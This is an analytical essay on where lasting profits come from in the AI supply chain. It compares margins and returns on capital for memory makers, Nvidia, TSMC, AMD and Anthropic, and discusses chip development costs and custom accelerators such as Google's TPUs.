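# Where lasting competitive advantages come from in AI infrastructure

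## What a moat is and how the AI industry is layered

The AI industry depends on suppliers of chips, rented computing power and data, and these suppliers differ widely in how much of their revenue they keep as profit. Investors attribute part of the difference to moats. A moat is an advantage that lets a firm earn more than its cost of capital (the return investors require for the use of their money) for years, because rivals cannot cheaply copy or avoid it. The image comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who said in 1994 that what mattered most was "how big a moat there is around the business" (quoted in Mauboussin and Callahan, 2013, *Measuring the Moat*). A later edition of that report (Mauboussin, 2016) splits value creation into the gap between a firm's return on capital and its cost of capital, and how long the firm can maintain that gap. Anyone can estimate the gap from published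 accounts, but how long it will last is much harder to know, and most disputes about AI suppliers are about this second question.

People often use the word "moat" for things that are not moats, such as a technical lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) shows that by the autumn of 2024 many models had matched or passed it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. MMLU separates the leading models poorly, because nearly all of them came to score high on it, but GPT-4's lead had clearly shrunk. A lead can still give a company time to build something more durable. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives the example of Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data. Snowflake was the first to separate storage from computing, and it used the head start to work its product into its customers' data pipelines. Those customers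 then faced a switching cost, which is whatever a customer must spend or lose to change supplier.

A large market share isn't a moat. Nvidia serves most of the market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025). That share alone doesn't show whether buyers stay because switching is expensive, because Nvidia's product is currently the best, or because nobody else has chips to sell.

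The last of these possibilities involves a scarcity rent, which is extra profit that exists only while supply falls short of demand. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in May that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that prices for one-year rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40% from their low in October 2025. The H100 dates from 2022 and became no harder to copy over those months. Its owners earned more because customers wanted more computing than anyone could supply.

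Network effects are a more promising source of lasting profit. A product has a network effect when it is worth more to each user because others use it. The effect can be direct, as with a messaging service, or indirect, as when a popular operating system attracts more programs. In a data network effect, usage produces data that improves the product, and the better product attracts more usage. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have modelled when this loop protects a leader. Asoni and colleagues thought both ordinary and data network effects were largely missing from generative AI in mid-2025, since most people used the tools alone and developers struggled to turn complicated conversations into automatic improvement. They thought this could change as applications came to rely on proprietary data.

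### The layers

*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. When analyzing profits, it helps to split computing power into components and chip design, and to separate firms that sell data from firms that help customers manage their own data.

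We can see how the layers fit together by following a payment. Suppose a law firm subscribes to Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers. Harvey is an application developer, a company that sells a product for a particular use and relies on models that others have trained. It pays model labs such as Anthropic, which train large general-purpose models and charge by the token, a fragment of text. The labs rent accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models, from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon) or neoclouds (newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators).

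Cloud providers buy many of their accelerators from Nvidia, a chip designer that owns no chip factories. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the manufacturing process in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia sends a design file to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the processor and packages it with fast memory from component makers such as SK Hynix. Other Taiwanese firms assemble the racks.

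Data enters the industry at more than one layer. Labs pay suppliers such as Surge AI, which recruits people to write and grade training examples. Harvey's customer may keep its records on a data platform such as Snowflake, and an AI application becomes more useful to the customer once it can read them.

In this chain, one firm's price is the next firm's cost, so a supplier that raises its price takes profit from its customer unless the customer can pass the increase on. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026) traces these payments and finds that reported margins are concentrated at the chip end, while most model labs still report operating losses. End users also gain, but financial accounts don't record that gain.

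AI companies often operate in more than one layer. Amazon designs its own accelerators, and Google works in nearly every layer, from chips to consumer applications. Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify the annual filings of large American AI firms, and found that the average firm had expanded from about two layers in the early 2000s to three or four. It is therefore hard to tell from a company's total profit which layer produced it.

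### Gross margin and return on invested capital

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what was sold, before research, sales and administration. If P is the price and C the direct cost, the gross margin m is (P − C)/P. Rearranging gives

P/C = 1/(1 − m).

A 50% margin means the price is twice the direct cost, and a 75% margin means it is four times the direct cost. Each additional point of margin requires a larger price increase than the last. Going from 75% to 80% raises the price from four times the direct cost to five, an increase of a quarter.

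A high margin leaves room for rivals. If a seller has a 75% margin, a competitor with the same direct costs could halve the price and still earn a 50% margin. A customer could make its own version at twice the seller's direct cost and still pay half as much per unit, excluding design costs. If nobody does either, the obstacle may be a moat, but it may also be that every suitable factory is full or that the cost of the design would cancel out the savings.

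A high gross margin alone does not prove a moat, because a shortage can quickly produce a high margin. If a memory maker sells a part for $1.00 that costs it $0.60, its margin is 40%. If a shortage then raises the price sixfold and the direct cost stays the same, the margin becomes 90%, even though the factory, the product and the competitors have not changed. Margins can also jump because costs fall. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within a few months of 2026, mostly because better software and newer chips made each token cheaper to produce. That margin could fall again if rivals get the same savings and cut their prices.

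Gross margin also leaves out research, which is a large expense for chip designers and model labs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest each of their models makes money, yet the companies' results do not look profitable. A lab can earn a good margin on its current model and spend more than that on training the next one.

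Return on invested capital comes closer to the definition of a moat. It is operating profit after tax divided by the capital tied up in the business. McKinsey's *Value* makes the comparison with the cost of capital the first principle of corporate finance: a company creates value only by investing at returns above that cost. Two invented firms show how far the measures can diverge, if each has revenue of $100 million and pays 20% tax:

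| | Chip designer | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 75% | 10% |
| Research, sales and administration | $60 million | $4 million |
| Operating profit after tax | $12 million | $4.8 million |
| Capital tied up | $150 million | $24 million |
| Return on invested capital | 8% | 20% |

If investors require 10%, the assembler creates value and the designer does not, despite a gross margin seven and a half times as high.

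Accountants treat most research as a running expense rather than an investment, so the capital figure includes little of the years of work behind a chip. This makes a successful designer's return on capital look higher than it would if research counted as investment. *Return on Invested Capital* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) reviews how counting such intangible investments changes the results. A shortage also raises return on capital, just as it raises gross margin, so one good year on either measure is weak evidence of a moat.

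### Knowledge and complementary assets

A firm's accounts show that it is profitable, but not why rivals haven't taken the profit. To explain that, *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, uses a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986. The first part, appropriability, is a firm's ability to keep the knowledge behind its innovation from leaking, by relying on patents, secrecy or skills that are hard to write down. The second part is complementary assets, the things other than the invention itself that a firm needs in order to profit from it, such as factories, computing power or distribution.

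Who is likely to profit from an invention depends on whether the knowledge leaks and whether the complementary assets are scarce. If the knowledge leaks and the assets are easy to get, imitators enter and customers receive most of the benefit. If the knowledge leaks but a few firms control the assets, those firms profit, even if someone else made the invention. An inventor who keeps the knowledge secret has a chance to profit in either case, but must still bargain with the owners of any scarce asset. Complementary assets can also outlast an advantage in knowledge. For example, brand and distribution kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in insulin for decades after their formulation patents expired.

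The authors list six such assets for AI: computing power for training, the capacity to serve a model to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of non-public data, and data network effects. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep capable firms out for long, though they grant that unpublished methods and hands-on skill protect the leaders for a while.

On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests from researchers for its Llama model, someone posted the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on the forum 4chan. Within a month, outside developers had released several improved variants. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were descended from Llama by the end of 2023. A memo leaked from Google, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", cited this sort of progress as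 a sign that open-source developers would overtake the large labs.

So the knowledge leaked quickly, but the leak didn't give anyone the means to train the next Llama, for which Meta was assembling 350,000 H100s, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Many customers also kept adopting proprietary models. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay said that for firms that need such capabilities, "the only games in town are the big players".

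Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone at lower cost than several could. They reasoned that training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is cheap, so average cost falls with every additional user. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

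Asoni and colleagues point out that running a model takes substantial computing and energy. Even at the 70% margin that Nishball and colleagues estimate for Anthropic, the direct cost is 30% of the price, a much larger share than for ordinary software. An asset can also be profitable for its owner without keeping entrants out. For example, a new lab can rent computing from a cloud provider, which then collects part of whatever the lab earns.

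### Three accounts of who keeps the profit

The disagreement about AI profits comes down to which complementary assets will stay scarce, and three accounts compete.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, holds a version of the view that the suppliers of computing keep the profit. He told Patel that turning electricity into valuable tokens is too hard to become a commodity, and that Nvidia's great treasure is the ecosystem around CUDA, its programming platform and libraries, together with several hundred million GPUs already in use.

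Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the database company Oracle, thinks that owners of data will keep their competitive advantage. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data*, he said on a December 2025 earnings call that all the large models learn from the same public internet and are therefore fast becoming interchangeable. The value would then lie in companies' private data. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) partly supports this with a theoretical model in which better AI helps data-rich firms most, but firms with weak AI can catch up if they get access to data that someone else has already processed.

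In the remaining account, competition erodes suppliers' profits, and those profits shift to applications. The venture firm DVC argues that applications ended up with most of the value in every major computing wave, from mainframes to the cloud. TBR's *Closing the Gap* also sees value moving toward applications, but notes that chip vendors still take the largest share.

Model labs don't fit neatly into any of the three layers. Nishball and colleagues think that profit moved from infrastructure to the labs in 2026. A lab that sells a coding agent directly to programmers is also partly an application developer.

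### Three tests

Three questions help to decide between these accounts. An advantage has to do well on all of them to count as a moat.

One test of a moat is whether the profit would survive ample supply. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years. If he is right, any profit that depends on a bottleneck should fade in about that time, including some of SK Hynix's 76% operating margin, which Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites. The test also applies to labs. Nishball and colleagues give two reasons for expecting labs to keep their margins, and one is that no lab has enough computing to serve the whole market. That reason no longer holds once computing becomes plentiful.

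The test of a moat is whether a well-funded rival could copy the advantage, and how fast. The test assumes a well-funded rival because the likely challengers have plenty of money. Fortune (2025) reported that the analyst Benedict Evans saw no moat in AI models except access to capital. At the time, the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $300 billion in a year. Needing billions of dollars keeps out a startup but not Google. Google would be slowed by advantages that take time to build however much a rival spends, such as years of design work or the habits of millions of programmers.

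Customers can stop paying for a product even if no one has copied it. Google, for example, did not have to reproduce Nvidia's chips to train its Gemini models, because it uses its own accelerators, called TPUs. Businesses can also split their work among suppliers, and Asoni and colleagues found in a survey that companies were using several AI providers at once. Where leaving is costly, whether it is worthwhile depends on how the savings compare with the cost of moving. A company that would save $10 million a year by switching, and would have to spend $15 million to move, recovers that cost in eighteen months.

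## What each layer earns

In the autumn of 2026, memory makers had the highest margins in the AI supply chain. Micron kept 87 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, and Nvidia kept about 75. Micron also had a higher operating margin than Nvidia, which is the share of revenue left after subtracting research, sales and administrative costs as well.

| Company | Main products | Revenue in latest quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating margin a year earlier |
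|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Memory | $54.2 billion | 87.0% (adjusted) | 81% | 32% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | about $79 billion | – | 80% | about 47% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators and networking | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% | 63% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 59% | 51% |
| AMD | Processors and accelerators | $13.4 billion | 54% | 21% | about 14% |
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | over 70% (outside estimate, spring 2026) | −3% | – |

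These figures come from the companies' own quarterly statements, except Anthropic's gross margin, which is the SemiAnalysis estimate. None of them are audited, because auditors sign off annual accounts. Nvidia's results, published in November, cover the quarter to 25 October. Anthropic's other figures come from the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, as described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The rest come from press reports of company results: 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, for Micron; Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, for SK Hynix; 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, for TSMC; and 凤凰网 (2026), *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, for AMD. The year-earlier margins for SK Hynix and AMD are calculated from the growth rates in those reports.

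Micron and SK Hynix together made about $107 billion of operating profit in the quarter, compared with $77.5 billion for Nvidia and about $27 billion for TSMC. Some of the two memory makers' profit came from memory for phones and ordinary computers.

### Shortage profits and steadier ones

Micron's sales grew almost fivefold in a year, and its operating profit grew twelvefold. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the company's 87% gross margin to rising prices. Micron's memory for consumer computers became as profitable as the rest of its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the unit selling it was the only one at Micron to ship less memory in the quarter.

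Micron also expects the gap in profitability between ordinary memory and HBM, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator, to narrow as HBM prices rise. This implies that ordinary memory is currently more profitable. HBM is much harder to make, so one would expect it to be more profitable if Micron's profit came mainly from manufacturing skill. A general shortage of memory explains the pattern better, so most of the increase in Micron's margin looks like a scarcity rent.

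The shortage could still last for years. SK Hynix expects it to persist through 2030, according to Nam, and Evertiq reports that Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028. Both forecasts are longer than the two or three years Jensen Huang gave for any bottleneck, but both companies benefit when customers believe them.

Nvidia's gross margin moved much less, from 73.4% to 74.8%, in a year when its revenue doubled and memory prices soared. It evidently recovered its higher costs, most likely by charging more. A lasting competitive advantage would explain the steady margin, but so would a long-running shortage, since accelerators were scarce at both the start and the end of that year. Financial results from a boom aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, or to show whether today's profits will last.

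The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous analysis of Nvidia's filings, doubts that a 75% gross margin will last. Memory makers increasingly sell on multi-year contracts with minimum prices, while Nvidia's customers can generally cancel orders on short notice without penalty. Three direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. If they paused buying while they put earlier purchases to use, Nvidia's revenue would fall faster than its costs.

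Nvidia could lose much of its pricing power and remain extremely profitable. Its direct costs are about 25 cents per dollar of sales, and its other operating expenses are about 8 cents. If it cut prices by 20% and sold the same number of chips at the same cost, its gross margin would fall to about 69% and its operating margin to about 59%, which is about the same as TSMC's now. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, raised the company's forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

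A margin can also fall for reasons unrelated to competition. TSMC's gross margin was 6.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier but 1.3 points lower than in the previous quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the decline to growing shipments of chips made with TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometre. That process accounted for only 8% of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips.

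### Two chip designers with different margins

AMD is the closest comparison for Nvidia, because it also designs accelerators and has TSMC manufacture them. Nvidia's prices are on average four times its direct costs, and AMD's are a little over twice. This difference accounts for 21 points of the 46-point gap between their operating margins.

The other 25 points come from scale. Nvidia's operating expenses for the quarter, mostly research, were $9.2 billion, roughly twice AMD's. But Nvidia's revenue was almost nine times AMD's, so operating expenses took up 8% of Nvidia's sales and about a third of AMD's. A rival that matched Nvidia's prices and production costs would therefore still earn much less until its sales grew.

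The comparison is somewhat unfair to AMD, which also sells chips for games consoles and personal computers. Its data center business, which includes accelerators and server processors, made an operating profit of $2.9 billion on $8.5 billion of revenue, a margin of 34%. That margin excludes some costs included in AMD's company-wide results, and it is still only half of Nvidia's.

### Anthropic's loss

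Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. The company attributes the change mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. The short-term bill was $5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Each 10% cut in that bill would add about three percentage points to Anthropic's operating margin.

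Expensive computing is only part of why Anthropic went from profit to loss. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. This margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, but multiplying it by revenue gives an adjusted profit that rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The excluded items grew by nearly $2 billion, which is more than the whole swing from profit to loss, so Anthropic would have stayed profitable without that increase. Expensive computing still reduced profit, since Anthropic would have made about $700 million more at the earlier 19% margin.

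Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the adjusted margin overstates what they earn. It is more useful for seeing how much the price of computing matters. Nolan also reports that price cuts on some models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic was also paying more for part of its computing at the time.

### Accounting traps

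Published gross margins are not a reliable basis for adding clouds, data suppliers and application developers to this ranking, because companies have some freedom in what they count as a direct cost.

Depreciation makes the biggest difference to gross margin for companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company pays for its accelerators up front and spreads the cost over their expected useful life, which is disputed. Suppose it has $100 of revenue, $25 of electricity, rent and staff costs in its data centers, $45 of depreciation and $15 of other expenses. If it includes depreciation in the cost of sales, its gross margin is 30%. If it reports depreciation on a separate line further down, its gross margin is 75%, the same as Nvidia's. Its operating margin is 15% in both cases.

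The revenue that a training-data supplier reports depends on how it accounts for contractor pay. Suppose a supplier bills a lab $100 and pays $70 of it to the contractors who write the examples. It can report $100 of revenue with a 30% gross margin. A marketplace that connects the same contractors with the same lab, and counts only its fee, reports $30 of revenue with a gross margin near 100%. Both companies have $30 left to run the business. So a data supplier that reports $1 billion of revenue may have much less gross profit than a software company that reports the same amount.

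Anthropic's accounts involve a similar choice. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the company counts sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, meaning at the full price the customer pays. If a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving the model costs $30, Anthropic has $50 left. That is a 50% margin on the $100, but a lab that counted only its own $80 share as revenue would report a margin of 62.5%. Comparing labs' revenue or margins therefore requires knowing which method each uses.

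Free users matter most for chatbots and other consumer applications. A company with $100 of revenue might spend $30 on computing for its paying customers and $40 on computing for people who use the product free. If it treats the $40 as a marketing expense, on the grounds that some of those people will later subscribe, its gross margin is 70%. If it treats all computing as a direct cost, the margin is 30%. Counting the $40 as marketing is reasonable when many free users later subscribe. When few do, the company is permanently giving away a large part of its product, and the higher margin leaves out the cost of doing so.

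Net profit can mislead too, so operating margin is the better basis for comparison. A chip supplier that owns shares in a customer can record a gain when investors decide the customer is worth more, even if it sells no more chips, and gains on any other investment have the same effect. SK Hynix's operating profit rose 38% from the second quarter to the third, yet its net profit fell 58%, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. The third-quarter results and these changes imply a second-quarter net profit of about 95 trillion won on an operating profit of about 60 trillion, so at least 35 trillion won must have come from outside its operations. A likely source is its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, since *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix is paying a special dividend out of its gains on Kioxia.

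The chip designers show milder signs of the same thing. In the second quarter, AMD (2026) reported net income of $2.3 billion, more than its operating income of $2.0 billion. Nvidia's net income was 94% of its operating income in the quarter to July and 84% in the quarter to October, which suggests it had larger gains outside its operations in the earlier quarter.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value. These are debts that holders can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable when investors value the company more highly, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. The net loss therefore has little to do with how much Anthropic earns from selling models.

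### How return on capital changes the order

Ranking these companies by return on invested capital probably changes the order. It helps to split the measure into two parts:

return on invested capital = operating margin after tax × (annual revenue ÷ invested capital).

Micron's operating margin is about 1.2 times Nvidia's, but Nvidia probably earns the higher return on capital. Micron has to build and equip its own memory factories, whereas Nvidia owns none, so each dollar of Micron's sales very probably requires more than about 1.2 times as much capital as a dollar of Nvidia's. If the two pay tax at the same rate, that is enough to give Nvidia the higher return.

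The reversal would not have appeared a year earlier, because Nvidia's operating margin was then twice Micron's. The shortage raised prices, which increased both parts of the formula for Micron, its margin and its revenue from each factory. If Micron's capital had stayed the same, a twelvefold rise in operating profit would have raised its return twelvefold.

Nvidia's return on invested capital looks better than it otherwise would because most commitments to suppliers aren't included in invested capital until Nvidia pays. The Primer Desk counts $119 billion of these commitments as of April 2026, and argues that Nvidia no longer has a business that needs little capital. The commitments expose Nvidia to losses if demand falls, much as owning a factory would.

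The problem is larger for Anthropic, which rents most of its computing. Its filing lists about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. A return calculated on the capital Anthropic has today would leave out most of the risk from these commitments.

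### Use without revenue

A product can also be widely used and earn its makers little. Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the revenue. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) takes both figures from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report. By these figures, proprietary models bring in about twelve times as much revenue per unit of work.

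That isn't a comparison of prices for the same task. Customers may well give their most valuable work to proprietary models and use open ones for high-volume routine jobs. Part of the gap also comes from what counts as model revenue. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own accelerators pays the model's developer nothing, but the money it spent on the accelerators counts as revenue for Nvidia and the memory makers.

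Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has another explanation. He thinks proprietary developers earn more because of the software around the model, which controls what an application can access and remember, and is expensive for customers to leave. Mozilla has a stake in this argument because it campaigns for open software, but the argument is plausible. Competition is a simpler explanation, and it would hold even if customers could leave for free. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can offer it, and rivals will push its price down towards the cost of running it.

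## Long development cycles and fixed costs in chips

A company that wants to offer its own AI accelerator has to start about three years ahead, and it spends hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knows whether the chip works. By comparison, a cloud company can offer a new open-weight model within days of its release. The delay and expense of developing a chip keep out most of Nvidia's would-be rivals, and investors often count them among its competitive advantages. They are much less of an obstacle to Google and Amazon, which need enough accelerators to justify designing their own.

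### From architecture to a working rack

The table gives rough times for the stages of developing a large accelerator on one of TSMC's newest manufacturing processes. Some stages overlap, and a whole project usually takes two and a half to four and a half years.

| Stage | Work | Typical time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing the arithmetic units, memory and links between chips | 6–12 months | A small team of senior engineers |
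| Design | Writing the logic, then laying out transistors and wires | 12–18 months | Hundreds of engineers, design software, licensed circuits |
| Verification | Simulating the design to find errors | Alongside design | Often more engineers than design itself |
| First silicon | Making the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and the first wafers | 3–5 months | Tens of millions of dollars for a set of masks |
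| Testing and correction | Finding and fixing faults in real chips | 6–12 months | Millions of dollars for each revision |
| Packaging | Joining the processor to stacks of HBM | Weeks per batch | Specialized factory capacity |
| Rack integration | Connecting dozens of chips with power, cooling, networking and software | 6–12 months, mostly alongside testing | Prototype racks and engineers at customers' sites |
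| Volume production | Raising output and the share of chips that work | 3–6 months | Wafers and memory ordered months ahead |

Chip architects have to guess which models customers will be running several years later. In the Sequoia podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, says that the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed parts of its V3 model to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's TPUs run V3 badly but are excellent at running other models. A company can correct a wiring mistake with new masks, but if its arithmetic units are the wrong size for the popular models, it has to wait for the next generation of the chip.

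Verification takes so many people because mistakes are expensive to fix after manufacture. A software company can often fix a bug in an afternoon, whereas a chip designer has to pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers. In 2024, too few of Nvidia's first Blackwell chips worked, and the company had to change a mask before it could raise production.

International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has estimated that designing a chip costs about $50 million for the old 28-nanometre process and $540 million for the much newer 5-nanometre one. A full accelerator platform costs far more, because it needs several kinds of chip and a lot of software. Huang told CNBC in 2024 that Nvidia had spent about $10 billion developing Blackwell.

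Customers also take on risk at the end of the process. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that a one-gigawatt site costs $50–60 billion, including about $15–17 billion for land, power and buildings. A buyer who fills such a site with accelerators that don't work well together could lose far more than the price difference between two suppliers. Experience reduces the risk. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers got Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous Grace Blackwell racks took.

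AI is starting to shorten the design work. Amazon used AI agents to run hundreds of experiments in parallel on cutting the power consumption of its next accelerator, Trainium4. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), the agents did months of circuit optimization in less than a week and made an important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

Faster design would only partly lower the time barrier. If design takes 15 months of a 40-month project and AI agents halve that, the project still takes 32.5 months, because wafers spend just as long in the factory and engineers still have to test real chips. Nvidia can use agents too, so its rivals wouldn't necessarily gain on it.

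### A new chip every year

Nvidia releases a new platform every year by developing several generations at once, since each takes several years. It plans to release Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. If a chip takes four years to develop, a company that releases one every year needs four projects running: one in architecture, one in design, one in testing and one entering production. Each year it pays the equivalent of one complete chip project, twice as much as a rival that releases a chip every two years. Nvidia saves some of this by making Vera Rubin Ultra an enlarged version of Vera Rubin instead of a new design.

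A rival's chip has to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling when that chip is ready. Suppose Nvidia's performance per dollar rises by 50% a year and the rival needs three years to develop its chip. To match Nvidia, the rival has to aim for 1.5³, or about 3.4 times, today's performance per dollar. If it finishes a year late, Nvidia will have improved by another 50%, and the rival will have to charge a third less than it planned. A product with a direct cost of $50 that was going to sell for $100 would sell for $67, and its gross margin would fall from 50% to 25%.

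Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia was the only company making a big leap every year, and he pointed to how many custom chips other companies had canceled. The claim to be the only one is now harder to defend. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's third and fourth new TPU systems of the year, though all four belong to one generation. Amazon is slower, since it launched Trainium3 in December 2025 and doesn't expect Trainium4 until the second half of 2027.

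### Fixed costs and Sutton's theory

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or ten million of them. Nvidia's operating expenses of $9.2 billion a quarter are only 8% of its sales. A rival with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would have to spend about 79% of that revenue to match them. Even with Nvidia's 74.8% gross margin, it would lose about half a billion dollars a quarter.

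A company with fixed costs F and gross margin m breaks even when its revenue is F/m. With $9.2 billion of fixed costs, it would need revenue of $12.3 billion a quarter at Nvidia's gross margin, or $17 billion at AMD's 54%.

Nvidia's operating expenses include sales and administration, but research and development made up 79% of them in the financial year to January 2025. If the share is still similar, Nvidia spends about $7.3 billion a quarter on research and development, and matching that alone would take 63% of the smaller rival's revenue.

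Nvidia's advantage has also been growing. A year earlier, it reported operating expenses of $5.8 billion on revenue of $57 billion, or about 10% of sales. Its operating expenses have since risen by 57%, but revenue grew faster, so they fell to 8% of sales.

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why an industry like this may never have many competitors, however large it becomes. It distinguishes two kinds of cost that a company can't recover if it leaves the industry. Exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, are set by technology. Companies choose endogenous sunk costs, mainly research and advertising, to make customers willing to pay more.

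In one of Sutton's simplest models, customers spend a total of S, and N identical firms each earn S/N² before paying a fixed cost F. Firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost, so

N = √(S/F).

If the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the market size S grows from $25 billion to $100 billion, the number of firms the market can support rises from five to ten.

The result changes when firms can buy quality with research. Suppose each 1% improvement in quality requires β% more spending. Every firm keeps spending until another dollar of research would add only a dollar of profit. Combining that condition with free entry gives

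N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

S no longer appears, so the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market. With β = 3, there is room for about three firms whether customers spend $25 billion or $100 billion, but each firm's research spending rises from about $2.5 billion to $10 billion. A larger market makes a better product more valuable, so firms spend more on research until they have used up the extra profit.

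Accelerators fit this description fairly well, since customers will pay a lot for a faster chip. But the model assumes that all the firms sell close substitutes. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton showed that an industry can support more firms if research for one group of customers does little to win another. Something like this may be happening in AI, which would let TPUs succeed without being the best chip for everyone. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that OpenAI's models are developing in a way that suits Nvidia's GPUs, while Anthropic's and Google's suit TPUs.

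The model also assumes that a firm must sell chips to recover its costs, but a big enough buyer can recover them from what it saves by using its own. If it saves 30%, a design budget of $3 billion a year pays for itself once the buyer would otherwise spend $10 billion a year on accelerators. The buyer also needs no sales force and doesn't have to support games, cars and scientific software, which Nvidia also supports.

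### How Google and Amazon built their own chips

Google's first TPU was a modest chip, made on a 28-nanometer process, that could run models but not train them. Google designed, verified, built and installed it in 15 months, according to a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues, and had it running in data centers by 2015. The second generation, announced in 2017, could do both, and Google began renting TPUs to outside customers the following year. Later versions added liquid cooling and optical switches that let thousands of chips work together.

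Vahdat, Google's chief technologist, recalls that the company designed TPUs for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation. Unlike a startup, Google had steady demand from its own services while the chips were still limited, and it did not need outside buyers to take a chance on them.

Google also bought some of the skills it lacked. Google decides on the architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn the design into a physical layout, supplies the circuits that move data quickly between chips, and manages manufacturing and packaging at TSMC. In Teece's terms, Broadcom provides complementary assets for a fee. The Information reported in 2025 that Google was also preparing to work with Taiwan's MediaTek, which would limit how much Broadcom can charge.

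For years, customers could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reported in July 2026 that Google had begun to sell them as hardware, although it kept most for itself. By October, Meta was using them to serve AI in production, according to *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

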